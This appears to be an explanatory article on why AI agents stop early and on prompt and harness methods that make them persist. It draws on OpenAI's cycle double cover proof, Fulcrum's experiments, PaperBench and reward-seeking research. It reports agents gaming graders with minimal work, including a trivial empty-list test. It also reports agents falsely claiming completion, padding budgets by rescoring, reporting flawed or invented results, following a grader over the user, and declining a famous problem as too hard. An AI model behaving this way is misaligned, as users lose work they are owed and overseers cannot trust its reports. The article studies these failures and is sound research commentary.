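| Refuse partial progress | Proofs for special kinds of graph, reductions to another unproved conjecture and computer checks up to a fixed size do not count |
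| Keep approaches diverse | Use up to 64 agents at once, keep the favoured approach from most of them early on, and redirect some if too many pursue one idea |
| Audit adversarially | Have agents attack every candidate proof, using a list of specific errors |
| Close off an easy exit | Do not answer that the conjecture is open, or search the web to find out whether it is |
| Keep going | Launch new rounds when approaches fail, and spend "at least 8 hours" before considering returning or giving up |

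In Howlett (2026), *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called most of the prompt "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". That is fair if effort includes managing the agents, which is the subject of the longest part of the prompt. Only a few lines tell the model to continue.

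Some of the management rules even require agents to stop. When an approach comes to depend on an unproved step as hard as the conjecture itself, the model should mark the approach as blocked and assign more agents to it only if one of them proposes a materially new mechanism. A rule like this guards against the fruitless repetition that FutureSearch saw, which is the opposite of giving up.

The prompt contains no idea for the proof, but whoever wrote it knew how attempts on this problem go wrong. For example, it tells the auditors to look for closed walks that are mistaken for cycles even though they reuse an edge, and for arguments that assume a statement equivalent to the conjecture without saying so. The prompt also suggests about ten kinds of approach, including "algebraic viewpoints" and "flow formulations". The final proof uses both, although they were already standard for this problem.

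OpenAI's instructions conflict on whether the model could return a partial result. If no proof passed the audit, the model was to report the strongest result it could prove rigorously and describe the remaining gap. But a few lines later, OpenAI told it to return only with a complete proof and never with a partial result. The model found a proof, so the run did not show which instruction it would have followed otherwise.

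Anthropic's brief for the inventor was much more lenient about partial results than OpenAI's prompt. This makes sense because the inventor's report went to other agents that could build on it, while OpenAI's model was returning its final answer to a person. Within the OpenAI run, subagents could also return partial results, but these had to be concrete lemmas or constructions, and the model was told to reject mere status reports.

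### An eight-hour minimum and a one-hour run

The run lasted just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the model did not follow the eight-hour clause as written. Read literally, the clause forbids even thinking about returning before eight hours have passed, even if the model has a proof.

The model may have treated the minimum as applying only while it had no proof, which would be sensible because OpenAI also told it to return once a complete proof had survived the audit. It may instead have added the agents' time together, since 64 agents working for an hour could do up to 64 hours of work. Or it may have ignored the minimum, as the related model GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes ignored time requests in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests.

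Howlett suggests that the eight-hour instruction was perhaps the most important part of the prompt. If it helped, it could only have done so by changing what the agents did during the first hour, for instance by making them less likely to report early that the problem was too hard. A single run is not enough to tell whether it had this effect.

### A short proof from old tools

The proof in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is about two pages long. It starts from two known facts. The first is that it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. The second is that if such a graph has no bridges, each edge can be given a three-digit binary label, other than 000, so that the labels at every vertex cancel out. For example, 100, 010 and 110 cancel because each digit position contains an even number of ones.

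The aim is then to give every edge two different labels so that, at every vertex, each label appears either twice or not at all. If this works, the edges with a given label form one or more separate cycles. Since every edge has two labels, it lies on exactly two cycles.

At a single vertex this is easy, because each edge can take the labels of the other two:

| Original label | New pair |
|---|---|
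| 100 | 010 and 110 |
| 010 | 100 and 110 |
| 110 | 100 and 010 |

Each label now appears twice, but the vertices at the two ends of an edge may require different pairs. We can adjust the pairs, because adding the same binary label to every entry at one vertex preserves the pattern there. The question is whether we can choose an addition for every vertex so that the two ends of each edge agree.

That question is a system of linear equations, and the proof shows that the system always has a solution. If it had none, some combination of the equations would add up to 0 = 1. But the relevant total counts certain edges once at each end, so it is always even and cannot equal 1.

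According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". He suspects that a person might have tried the natural labelling expecting it to fail, and moved on when the algebra did fail. The AI, by contrast, "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

That last claim is hard to accept as a general statement about AI, because in the AES case Mythos initially declined to try on the grounds that the problem was famously hard. Howlett reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid finding a new proof by pointing to earlier human failures. OpenAI had written a page and a half of instructions, many of them meant to prevent this, so the persistence Bloom describes may come as much from the prompt as from the model.

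### How mathematicians received the proof

When OpenAI announced the proof, Bloom's was the most detailed public assessment, and the proof had not yet been fully verified. Mathematicians have since checked it thoroughly, and Carmesin states in *The cycle double cover theorem* that it is correct. He also reports several independent formalisations in Lean: one of the core argument by Krystal Guo, another by himself and two colleagues, and one by OpenAI.

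Others have rewritten the proof to make it easier to follow. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) is a short version that Geelen wrote to clarify the argument for himself. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) is a version suitable for advanced undergraduates.

Oum also explains that the result implies Bondy's 1980 conjecture about the maximum number of cycles needed to cover certain graphs with three edges at every vertex. Other mathematicians had already shown that Bondy's limit holds if those graphs have cycle double covers. Several stronger conjectures remain open. OpenAI's method sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, one for each three-digit label, and mathematicians conjecture that five are always enough.

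The main criticism is about credit for earlier work. Bloom traces the central ideas at least as far back as a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which is not among OpenAI's ten references. He assumes that earlier work strongly influenced the proof, because models usually start by searching for all the related papers. But OpenAI had restricted web searches to ordinary background and standard theorems. The model could still have drawn on older papers from its training, but outsiders can't tell from the published documents where the idea came from.

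### Problems that only seemed hard

Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton University, found it surprising that such a well-known conjecture had a short proof. Sutherland's explanation is that experts and students may spend less time on a problem with a reputation for being hard, which helps it keep that reputation. He expects more cases of "supposedly 'hard' problems having 'easy' solutions found by LLMs".

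Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard University, made a related point about another OpenAI result, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. She thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

OpenAI's prompt told the agents to assume that a proof exists, which was correct for the cycle double cover conjecture. The same instruction would have sent them looking for a nonexistent proof of the unit distance conjecture. The person writing the prompt cannot know in advance whether a proof exists, so the adversarial audit matters as much as the encouragement.

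Bloom expects AI systems to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief". But he thinks these are probably a small proportion of open problems, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. He notes that AI companies are trying many problems at once and reporting only the successes. An agent that calls a famous problem too hard may therefore be right most of the time.

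## Experiments that encourage agents, block their exit or start them afresh

The AES and cycle double cover results had no matching runs without the extra instructions. In June 2026, Fulcrum, a research group that studies agents on long tasks, reported a controlled comparison on much smaller tasks in *Agents are under-elicited*. "Under-elicited" means that agents achieve less by default than the same models can with better prompts or a better harness. The best combination of changes raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85. Some other ways of keeping the agent working mostly led it to waste its budget.

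### A poetry task with a hidden judge

Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes the task, in which an agent has to find out what makes a judge score a poem highly. The agent writes guidelines, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, follows them to write poems on a set of topics. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then scores each poem against a rubric that the agent never sees. Every score uses up one "label", and the agent has a fixed number of labels. It decides how many to use on each version of its guidelines. When it stops, it submits a final version, and the judge scores poems written from that version on new topics.

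Each rubric gives partial credit for each of several features of style, modelled on poets such as Milton. Suppose a rubric rewards unrhymed verse, classical references and very long sentences. An agent that discovers only the unrhymed verse will see its score rise, and it may conclude that it has found everything the judge rewards.

The judges differ in how generously they score, so Fulcrum converts their scores to a common scale. On this scale, 0 is the score with no guidance and 1 is the score with guidelines written with the rubric in view. If a judge gives 3 points without guidance and 9 with those guidelines, an agent that gets 6 points scores 0.5. Scores can exceed 1 because guidelines written from the rubric aren't always the best.

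In most of the experiments, the agent also ran on Opus 4.6. Fulcrum used five judges, with several runs for each, and budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Agents with bigger budgets used more labels but a smaller share of them. With 10,000 labels, they stopped after about 2,600 on average and scored 0.47. Anthropic's newer Fable 5 beat every other model when labels were scarce, but it gained nothing from the largest budget and levelled off at about the same score as Opus 4.6.

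Early stopping is easier to recognise here than in research, because someone who can read the rubric can usually write better guidelines than the agent's. The agent has no information about how much better its guidelines could be.

### Telling the agent that a high score is possible

Fulcrum tried two additions to the prompt, separately and together. The first tells the agent that it can learn the judge's preferences from the scores, that guidelines with a near-perfect average exist (for example, around 9 on the judge's scale), and that a score of about 4 is "far from the best learnable behavior". The second gives advice on method, such as looking for qualitatively different hypotheses, comparing high- and low-scoring poems and running controlled comparisons.

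With 1,000 labels and GPT-5.5 as the agent, adding only the statement about achievable scores raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.412. Fulcrum says this increase was even larger than the one for Opus 4.6.

With 10,000 labels available, Opus agents that received both additions stopped after using fewer labels than those with the ordinary prompt, but they used about 1.3 times as many tokens and scored higher. They did more thinking per label. Anyone who judged persistence by unused labels would have concluded that the prompt made early stopping worse.

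Fulcrum interprets this as a change in the agent's feasibility belief. That is plausible, but the statement also contains useful information. An agent that has reached 4 points normally can't tell whether it is close to the maximum. Learning that 9 is possible shows that it has missed something important and that small adjustments to its guidelines probably won't be enough. A person given the same information would also have good reason to change approach, even without encouragement.

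To separate these two explanations, Fulcrum could tell agents that the task is feasible without mentioning a score, or give them the same statement when the judge's scores are random. If the agents in the second test kept using labels to look for a pattern that didn't exist, the statement would be changing their behaviour whether or not it was true.

In one experiment, Fulcrum added a long instruction to really try. The instruction explained what that means without referring to the particular task, and it brought no improvement. This suggests the information mattered more than the encouragement. But Fulcrum mentions the result only briefly and without figures, and says a better version might still work.

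The difference matters for research, where usually nobody can tell the agent whether success is possible. Fulcrum had designed the rubrics, so it had good reason to say that high scores were possible. But before anyone had found a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI told its model that one existed.

### Refusing to let the agent finish

Fulcrum also tested four changes to the harness. Two are forms of forced continuation, in which the harness prevents the agent from ending the run. The other two reduce how much earlier text the agent has in its context.

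| Change | What the harness does | Result with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Work harder" loop | Saves each submission and tells the agent to keep improving it | Most agents said they had run out of ideas and stopped using labels |
| Submission gate | Saves each submission and says the final evaluation opens once the agent has spent 95% of its labels | Agents used nearly all their labels but gained little from them |
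| Handoff | Ends the agent when it submits and starts a fresh one with its files, its latest guidelines and a summary | Among the highest scores |
| Frequent compaction | Shortens the context every 40,000 tokens, keeping about the last 5,000 in full | Among the highest scores |

In 13 of the 15 "work harder" runs, the agent eventually wrote that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options. It kept replying to the harness but stopped testing new guidelines. On average, these runs had more than half of their labels left. One agent called its guidelines "the optimal solution" after using 3,400 labels. Another said the same of guidelines that scored 4.125, which is about the level that Fulcrum's prompt describes as far from the best.

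These claims were too pessimistic on average, since agents running on the same model scored higher on the same budget with handoff or compaction. But an agent might really have run out of ideas even though better ones exist. Telling it to brainstorm again, as the loop did, gives it nothing new to work with.

The gate failed in a different way. Agents that knew how many labels they had to use began to request very large batches late in the run, mostly to rescore guidelines they had already tested. The gate rewarded using labels, and rescoring was the easiest way to use them. Scoring the same guidelines hundreds of times gives a precise average but reveals little about what else the judge might prefer.

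### Starting afresh

Combining handoff with both additions to the prompt gave the best results. With a budget of 10,000 labels, these runs used about 9,800 on average and scored 0.85, compared with 2,600 labels and 0.47 for the ordinary agent. They did better with all five judges. Fulcrum's methods also roughly doubled the score at the smaller budgets.

The extra labels brought diminishing returns, as the combined method used 3.8 times as many labels for 1.8 times the score. But it also scored higher than the ordinary agent at the same number of labels, so the gain didn't come only from running longer. Handoff helped even without the prompt, and Fulcrum found that the two seemed to strengthen each other.

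Fulcrum then tested whether fresh starts help when the agent already uses its whole budget. For a budget of 1,000 labels, Fulcrum ran five agents in sequence and told each that it had only 200. Each new agent took over when the previous one submitted. All the agents had the improved prompt. This setup scored higher than a single agent with the same prompt, although both setups used nearly all the labels. Frequent compaction also improved the score.

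With just 100 labels, starting a new agent after every 10 labels worked better than starting one after every 20, and both worked better than using a single agent. Fresh starts therefore do more than stop agents from submitting early.

A smaller stated budget might make an agent more careful with each label, which could explain part of this gain. But compaction helped without changing the stated budget, so a shorter context probably matters too.

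With 1,000 labels, the fresh starts and compaction also used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the improved prompt alone. The agents improved at about the same rate per token as before, but they kept improving for longer. Someone paying for laboratory measurements would see this as greater efficiency, because the agents made better use of each measurement, while someone paying for tokens would see it as greater persistence.

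A fresh agent might also do better by luck, because some runs will beat the first when a task is run again without new guidance (resampling). Fulcrum's list of methods doesn't include independent agents that share the budget and pass nothing on, so it is hard to tell how much the files and summary contributed.

Fulcrum tried using a manager agent to divide the budget among subagents and review their experiments, but this didn't improve the results.

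### How far the poetry results apply

Fulcrum calls its results an "existence proof" that such changes can have a large effect, and it has tested them on only one family of tasks. In this task, the agent can get a numerical score at any point until its labels run out, which isn't possible with a half-finished mathematical proof. The problem is also known to have a good answer, which makes persistence look more valuable than it would if some problems were impossible.

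Opus 4.6 was both agent and judge in the main experiments, so it may have been unusually good at predicting the judge's preferences. The GPT-5.5 result shows that the effect of the prompt doesn't depend on this pairing. Fulcrum doesn't report the same check for handoff or compaction.

Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model either. Its successor, Opus 5.5, used most of the available time in Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks, so the fact that Opus 4.6 used 26% of its labels with the largest poetry budget may be weak evidence of how newer models behave.

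### Removing the option to finish on PaperBench

An older experiment tested forced continuation on work closer to real research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. An agent gets the paper but not the original code, and has to write its own code and run the experiments. A language model then checks the submission against a detailed rubric written with one of the paper's authors. The score is a weighted percentage of the requirements met.

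The basic agent could work for up to 12 hours but could stop at any time. Starace and colleagues read some of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early. The agents claimed either that the replication was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

The researchers then removed the option to finish early. They also rewrote the prompts to encourage the agent to work on one piece at a time. They tested three models with this version:

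| Model | Could finish early | Could not finish early, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

OpenAI's o1 gained 11.2 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 4.9. Claude rarely finished early, so it had less to gain from a ban on doing so. Its lower score suggests that the new prompts suited it badly. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had blocked early finishing but kept the original prompts, though they did not test this.

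Both changes were made at once, so it is unclear how much of o1's gain came from each. The prompts alone could have helped o1, for example by making it start with code that was easy to get working.

Extra time also helped o1 little once it had the new setup. When the researchers ran it for 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%. They also graded its work on four papers at several points during the long run, and the score mostly levelled off after the first hour. If the other papers followed the same pattern, o1 made most of its gains early. A 12-hour run cost about $400 per paper.

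Progress levelled off with much of the task still to do, and keeping o1 at work didn't enable it to do the rest. People who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs were slower at first but overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) runs both the basic agent and the version that can't finish early, on a smaller set of tasks graded only on the code. It limits each agent to one hour because the PaperBench results showed little improvement after that.

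All the models in this experiment are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all of its time in Cole and colleagues' tests, so a similar ban would give it little extra time. Such a ban might still help a model that stops very early, such as Inkling.

### Making a model think for longer

Researchers can also force a model to continue within a single answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing. The model, which is not an agent and has no tools, writes a reasoning trace, then a marker that ends the trace, then its answer. To make it think for longer, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait" to the trace, and the model carries on from there.

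In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets two. The software stops the model from ending its trace and adds "Wait". The model rereads the question, counts again and gets the correct answer, three.

To build the model, the researchers trained an existing one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They tested it on three sets of questions: 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), 500 other competition problems (MATH500) and 198 doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). They also compared different words, blocking the end of each trace twice:

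| What the software added | AIME | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model could stop normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word lowered two of the scores and raised none. Adding "Wait" worked best overall, perhaps because it suggests that something in the previous reasoning needs checking.

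The improvements are small in absolute terms. On AIME, 50.0% is 15 correct answers out of 30, 53.3% is 16, and the paper's best result, 56.7%, is 17. The researchers blocked the end of the trace up to six times, by which point the gains had levelled off. Blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) casts further doubt on the method. In its tests, adding "Wait" sometimes improved performance, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference. On most problems, the answer barely changed, and the model often repeated what it had already said. On others, it switched back and forth between answers. According to the paper, longer thinking appears to help in such experiments mostly because models score poorly when they are cut off too soon.

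Muennighoff and colleagues also tried telling their model to think for a short or a long time. Telling it to think for longer could increase both the length of its reasoning and its score. But the best AIME score with this method was 36.7%, well below the 50.0% the model got with no instruction about length. An instruction to persist can therefore produce better results than an instruction to be brief, but worse results than no instruction about length.

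Another of their tests shows why it is risky to judge persistence by comparing long and short runs. They generated answers repeatedly until one fitted within a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that the model's reasoning was often short when it found the right approach immediately, and longer when it made a mistake and had to go back. Long reasoning could therefore be a sign of difficulty, even if more reasoning would help on a given problem.

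Models with better training already scored higher than this method when the paper appeared. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% on the same AIME problems, and DeepSeek's r1 scored 79.8%. Both companies had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and models trained this way learn to reason for longer without a program that inserts "Wait". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still presents budget forcing as a minimal example of a broader approach, in which a model gets better results by using more computation for search.

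### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Fulcrum's gate let the agent finish once it had spent enough, regardless of what it had learned. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researches and writes reports for businesses, in which the agent can finish once its result meets specific requirements.

The system first drafts an outline, reviews it and turns it into a list of objectives. It completes each objective after the ones it depends on, so that each part receives the information it needs without the whole history. For each objective, the agents collect information until they meet set criteria for sufficient evidence. Suppose a sales team asks for a report on a possible customer. If an agent using criteria like these had found only a general description of the company, it would have to keep searching before it could finish the section on the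 customer's current suppliers.

Choubey and colleagues tested the system on an internal sales task and on DeepResearch Bench, a public benchmark for research reports. They report that it performed best overall among the systems compared and that it reduced premature stopping. They credit both its control over context and its evidence criteria, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The shorter contexts may have helped for the same reasons as in Fulcrum's experiments.

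Evidence criteria avoid the main weakness of the gate, because repeating an old search doesn't satisfy them. But someone has to say in advance what evidence would be enough. That is feasible for a report on a customer. For a mathematical conjecture, "a complete proof" is a clear criterion, but an agent may have no way of meeting it. Improving a known bound has no clear criterion.

In a related experiment, *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave agents raw data to prepare for analysis. The data contained problems such as missing records and unconverted units, and the scorer checked whether the agent mentioned them and whether its output was correct. An agent that doesn't look for such problems can hand in a normal-looking table and consider the job done.

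The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a harness with four stages: plan, run, verify and resolve. In the planning stage, the harness prompts for possible problems before the work begins. With this harness, the share of relevant problems that the agent reported rose from about 0.74 to 0.90, and its average task score rose by roughly 25%. Haiku then did at least as well as the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without the harness, at about a quarter of the cost.

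Most of the gain came from the planning stage and from losing fewer answers to formatting errors. Having the agent criticise its work and try again contributed only about 6%. This experiment did not measure when agents stopped, but its result resembles Fulcrum's. In both, telling the agent at the start what to look for helped more than asking it to improve a finished answer. The scorer identified reported problems by matching keywords in the agent's text, so some of the increase may come from agents listing more possible problems without examining them more carefully.

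## Explanations for why models stop

Results on Fulcrum's poetry task improved when agents were told in the prompt that a high score was possible, and also when a fresh agent took over the work. The first improvement probably means that the agents had expected too little, and the second that something about the long run was holding them back. Stops with different causes can look the same, so which remedies work is some of the best evidence about causes.

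In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. According to Fortune (2026), she concluded that the tool had become "lazy", partly because it quit reasoning early and chose the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Someone who saw only the sessions could easily have blamed the model's abilities instead.

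The five explanations below attribute early stopping to the model or to the way its work is organised. Most began as impressions from people who build or use agents. Researchers have tested only some of them by changing the supposed cause and measuring what happened.

### A problem's reputation

Language models learn from text in which cryptographers have said for years that AES is secure and mathematicians have called certain conjectures notoriously hard. According to this explanation, a model therefore starts a famous problem with a low estimate of its chance of success, before it has tried anything. Further work seems to be worth little, so the model writes a closing message instead of making another tool call.

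The researcher on the AES project told Mythos roughly this, and the mathematicians Howlett mentions have a similar impression. Mythos cited the cipher's reputation when it declined to try, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

If the explanation is right, effort should depend on a problem's fame as well as its difficulty. The most direct test would be to change the names and wording of a famous problem so that the model doesn't recognise it, which should make the model try harder. Telling the model that success is possible should also help. Starting a fresh agent should help less, because it runs on a model that learned from the same text.

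In Fulcrum's experiment, telling GPT-5.5 that success was possible roughly tripled its score. But nobody has written that Fulcrum's poetry judge is impossible to please, so any low expectations must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from low early scores. The experiment suggests that low expectations can hold an agent back, but it doesn't test whether the literature causes them.

Agents also stop early on tasks with no reputation. *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested models in invented settings that took many steps to explore, such as an alien genetics laboratory. Some models submitted their results too early and others too late. A problem's reputation may make early stopping worse in mathematics and cryptography, but it can't be the only cause.

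### Working to a guessed grader

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each attempt, but the grader can't check everything. If an agent gets full marks for code that passes ten tests, it gets no extra reward for handling cases that those tests miss. An agent trained this way may learn to predict what a grader will check, do enough to pass, and stop.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu reports that large agents, during training and evaluation, speculated in their reasoning about which tests the evaluation would probably run. They wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, passed them and declared the task done without meeting the real requirement. On office-type work, they guessed roughly what the user expected and handed in something barely acceptable after very few steps.

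Fu takes an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind research project, in which an agent has to write a test before it writes the code. The agent writes a test that gives the program an empty list and expects an empty list back, then writes a program that always returns an empty list. The test is correct and the program passes it, but the program is useless for almost any other input.

Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole, for example by rewriting the tests it has to pass. Here the agent aims to do the least work it expects to be enough, without tampering with the grading.

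Fu's account is a practitioner's impression and includes no figures. Fu writes that forcing the agent to continue, or training it on better examples, can help a lot, and that the problem tends to get worse as models become more capable. Fei and colleagues' counts don't support the last claim, since the strongest models gave up least often, but they counted only agents that gave up at the first difficulty.

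Fu also says that Anthropic named the pattern "agentic laziness". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the term for models that stop too early, give incomplete answers or cut corners. But the passage is about training the model to track how much of its context it has used. It doesn't mention graders, so it doesn't support Fu's explanation.

The best evidence that models act on beliefs about graders comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, the prompt asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

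Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore created conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of another authority, such as the user. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions.

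If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points, which means the model tends to follow the grader over the user. A negative gap would mean it tends to follow the user.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training continued, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. They checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

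In these experiments, changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour. But the researchers measured coding style and honesty, not when agents stop. Researchers could test Fu's account using documents in which graders reward quick, minimal work and users want thorough work, and then documents in which those preferences are reversed.

That experiment could also show whether agents guess at a grader each time or have a habit of stopping once something passes. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can learn a narrow trick that earns rewards without reasoning about the reward process. Such a habit wouldn't depend on what the model believes about its grader, so it could also explain early stops in ordinary use, where models seldom think they are being tested. Fu cites OpenAI estimates that GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of representative conversations,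 and GPT-5.1 in about 4%.

In either case, an outside check should help if it is stricter than the check the agent expects or learned to satisfy. A weak check may just become a new target, as Fulcrum's submission gate did.

### Running out of context, or appearing to

An agent that is about to fill its context has a good reason to finish, since an incomplete answer may be better than none. It will finish too early if it underestimates how much room is left or overestimates how much the rest of the task needs. People call this "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

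Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) is an early report of a model taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete when it believed its context was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition saw this after switching its software agent, Devin, to Sonnet 4.5. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. A reminder at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early was not enough, so Cognition repeated it at the end.

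Cognition had more success with another fix, which was to turn on a context window of one million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000. The model then behaved normally. This is a good test of the explanation because the model appeared to have more room but couldn't use any more. However, Cognition published no figures for this fix.

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described similar problems with Sonnet 4.5 in March 2026. Starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff solved them, but compaction didn't, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. When Rajasekaran moved to Opus 4.5, early wrap-ups largely disappeared, and the harness no longer needed the fresh starts, which had become "dead weight" according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

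Fulcrum's fresh starts helped Opus 4.6, which came after the version that lost the problem, so they may have worked for another reason. Rajasekaran notes that models tend to lose coherence as the context fills, which could limit an agent's work even if it never expects to run out of context.

Awareness of the context limit can also make a model more persistent. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much context it had used. According to the system card, the model learned to wrap up when the limit was near and to reason more persistently when it was far away. Anthropic found that this training, together with other changes the card doesn't describe, reduced "laziness". This is consistent with Cognition's report if the harm comes from wrong estimates of the remaining context.

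Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested context anxiety more systematically with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. Six models tried 270 problems each, and according to the paper, all the solutions fitted well within the models' token limits.

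A panel of language models read the reasoning and sorted the failures into those where the model gave up, claiming that the task was too long for it, and those where it attempted a solution and got it wrong. The share where the model gave up ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The share was only 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with. Cognition saw the problem in long sessions with many tool calls, whereas each puzzle needs a single long answer. Every attempt at a puzzle also begins with an almost empty context, so starting again with a fresh context couldn't help. "Context anxiety" may therefore refer to two different problems.

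After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models overestimated by about 24% in attempts with signs of context anxiety and underestimated by 19% in the others. When the same model attempted the same number of disks, its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower in attempts with signs of anxiety. Correct answers were also 54% longer when the model had expressed anxiety.

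Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that a high estimate makes the model quit before it makes a genuine attempt. But the model gave its estimate only afterwards, so the estimate may be a result of giving up. Failed attempts with signs of anxiety also used more tokens than other failed attempts, which is hard to reconcile with quitting immediately.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. They took GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and trained it on reasoning that led to a correct solution and showed no anxiety. A control version learned from correct solutions whether or not they showed anxiety. Training used even numbers of disks, and the test used odd ones:

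| Disks | Solved before training | Solved after training | Solved by the control | Rate of anxiety, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 0.05, then 0.02 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% | 0.28, then 0.12 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.63, then 0.34 |

The training clearly reduced signs of anxiety but had little effect on success. Out of 30 problems at each number of disks, the model solved two more at five disks and one more at seven. So most of the seven-disk problems it had given up on were probably ones it couldn't solve anyway.

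The trained model also improved from 3.3% to 30.0% on a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid. The control reached 23.3%, so most of that gain probably came from practice on correct solutions.

### Reviews that change nothing

Fei and colleagues argue that agents lack a "metacognitive loop". They write that human researchers recognise the limits of what they know, check whether their results hold up, change the plan if they don't, and repeat. The agents in their study often found a serious flaw, but in 82.5% of runs they reported the result anyway.

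The paper's explanation is that a self-review is just more text written by the same model during the same run, and nothing in the system requires the agent to change its report in response. If this is right, asking for more self-review should do little. An outside check should help if it can block the report until the agent either repairs the result or withdraws the claim.

Fei and colleagues suggest this remedy but didn't test it. They note that a harness can act only on flaws the agent has written down. If the agent never considered a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing for the harness to flag.

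They conclude that the fault lies in the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents. This is weak evidence, since all eight also had the same instructions. The lack of a requirement to act on a review is as much a fault in the harness or the instructions as in the model.

A comparison between the models suggests that ability isn't the whole problem. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7 Max. But claims that the agent's own work didn't support were about equally common in all eight agents, so the stronger models were no better at checking their reports against their own files.

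Rajasekaran, at Anthropic, tested an outside check in practice. When agents judged their own output, they confidently praised work that a person would call mediocre. Rajasekaran gave the judging to a separate agent, which clicked through the finished application like a user and scored it on several criteria. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the work went back with detailed feedback.

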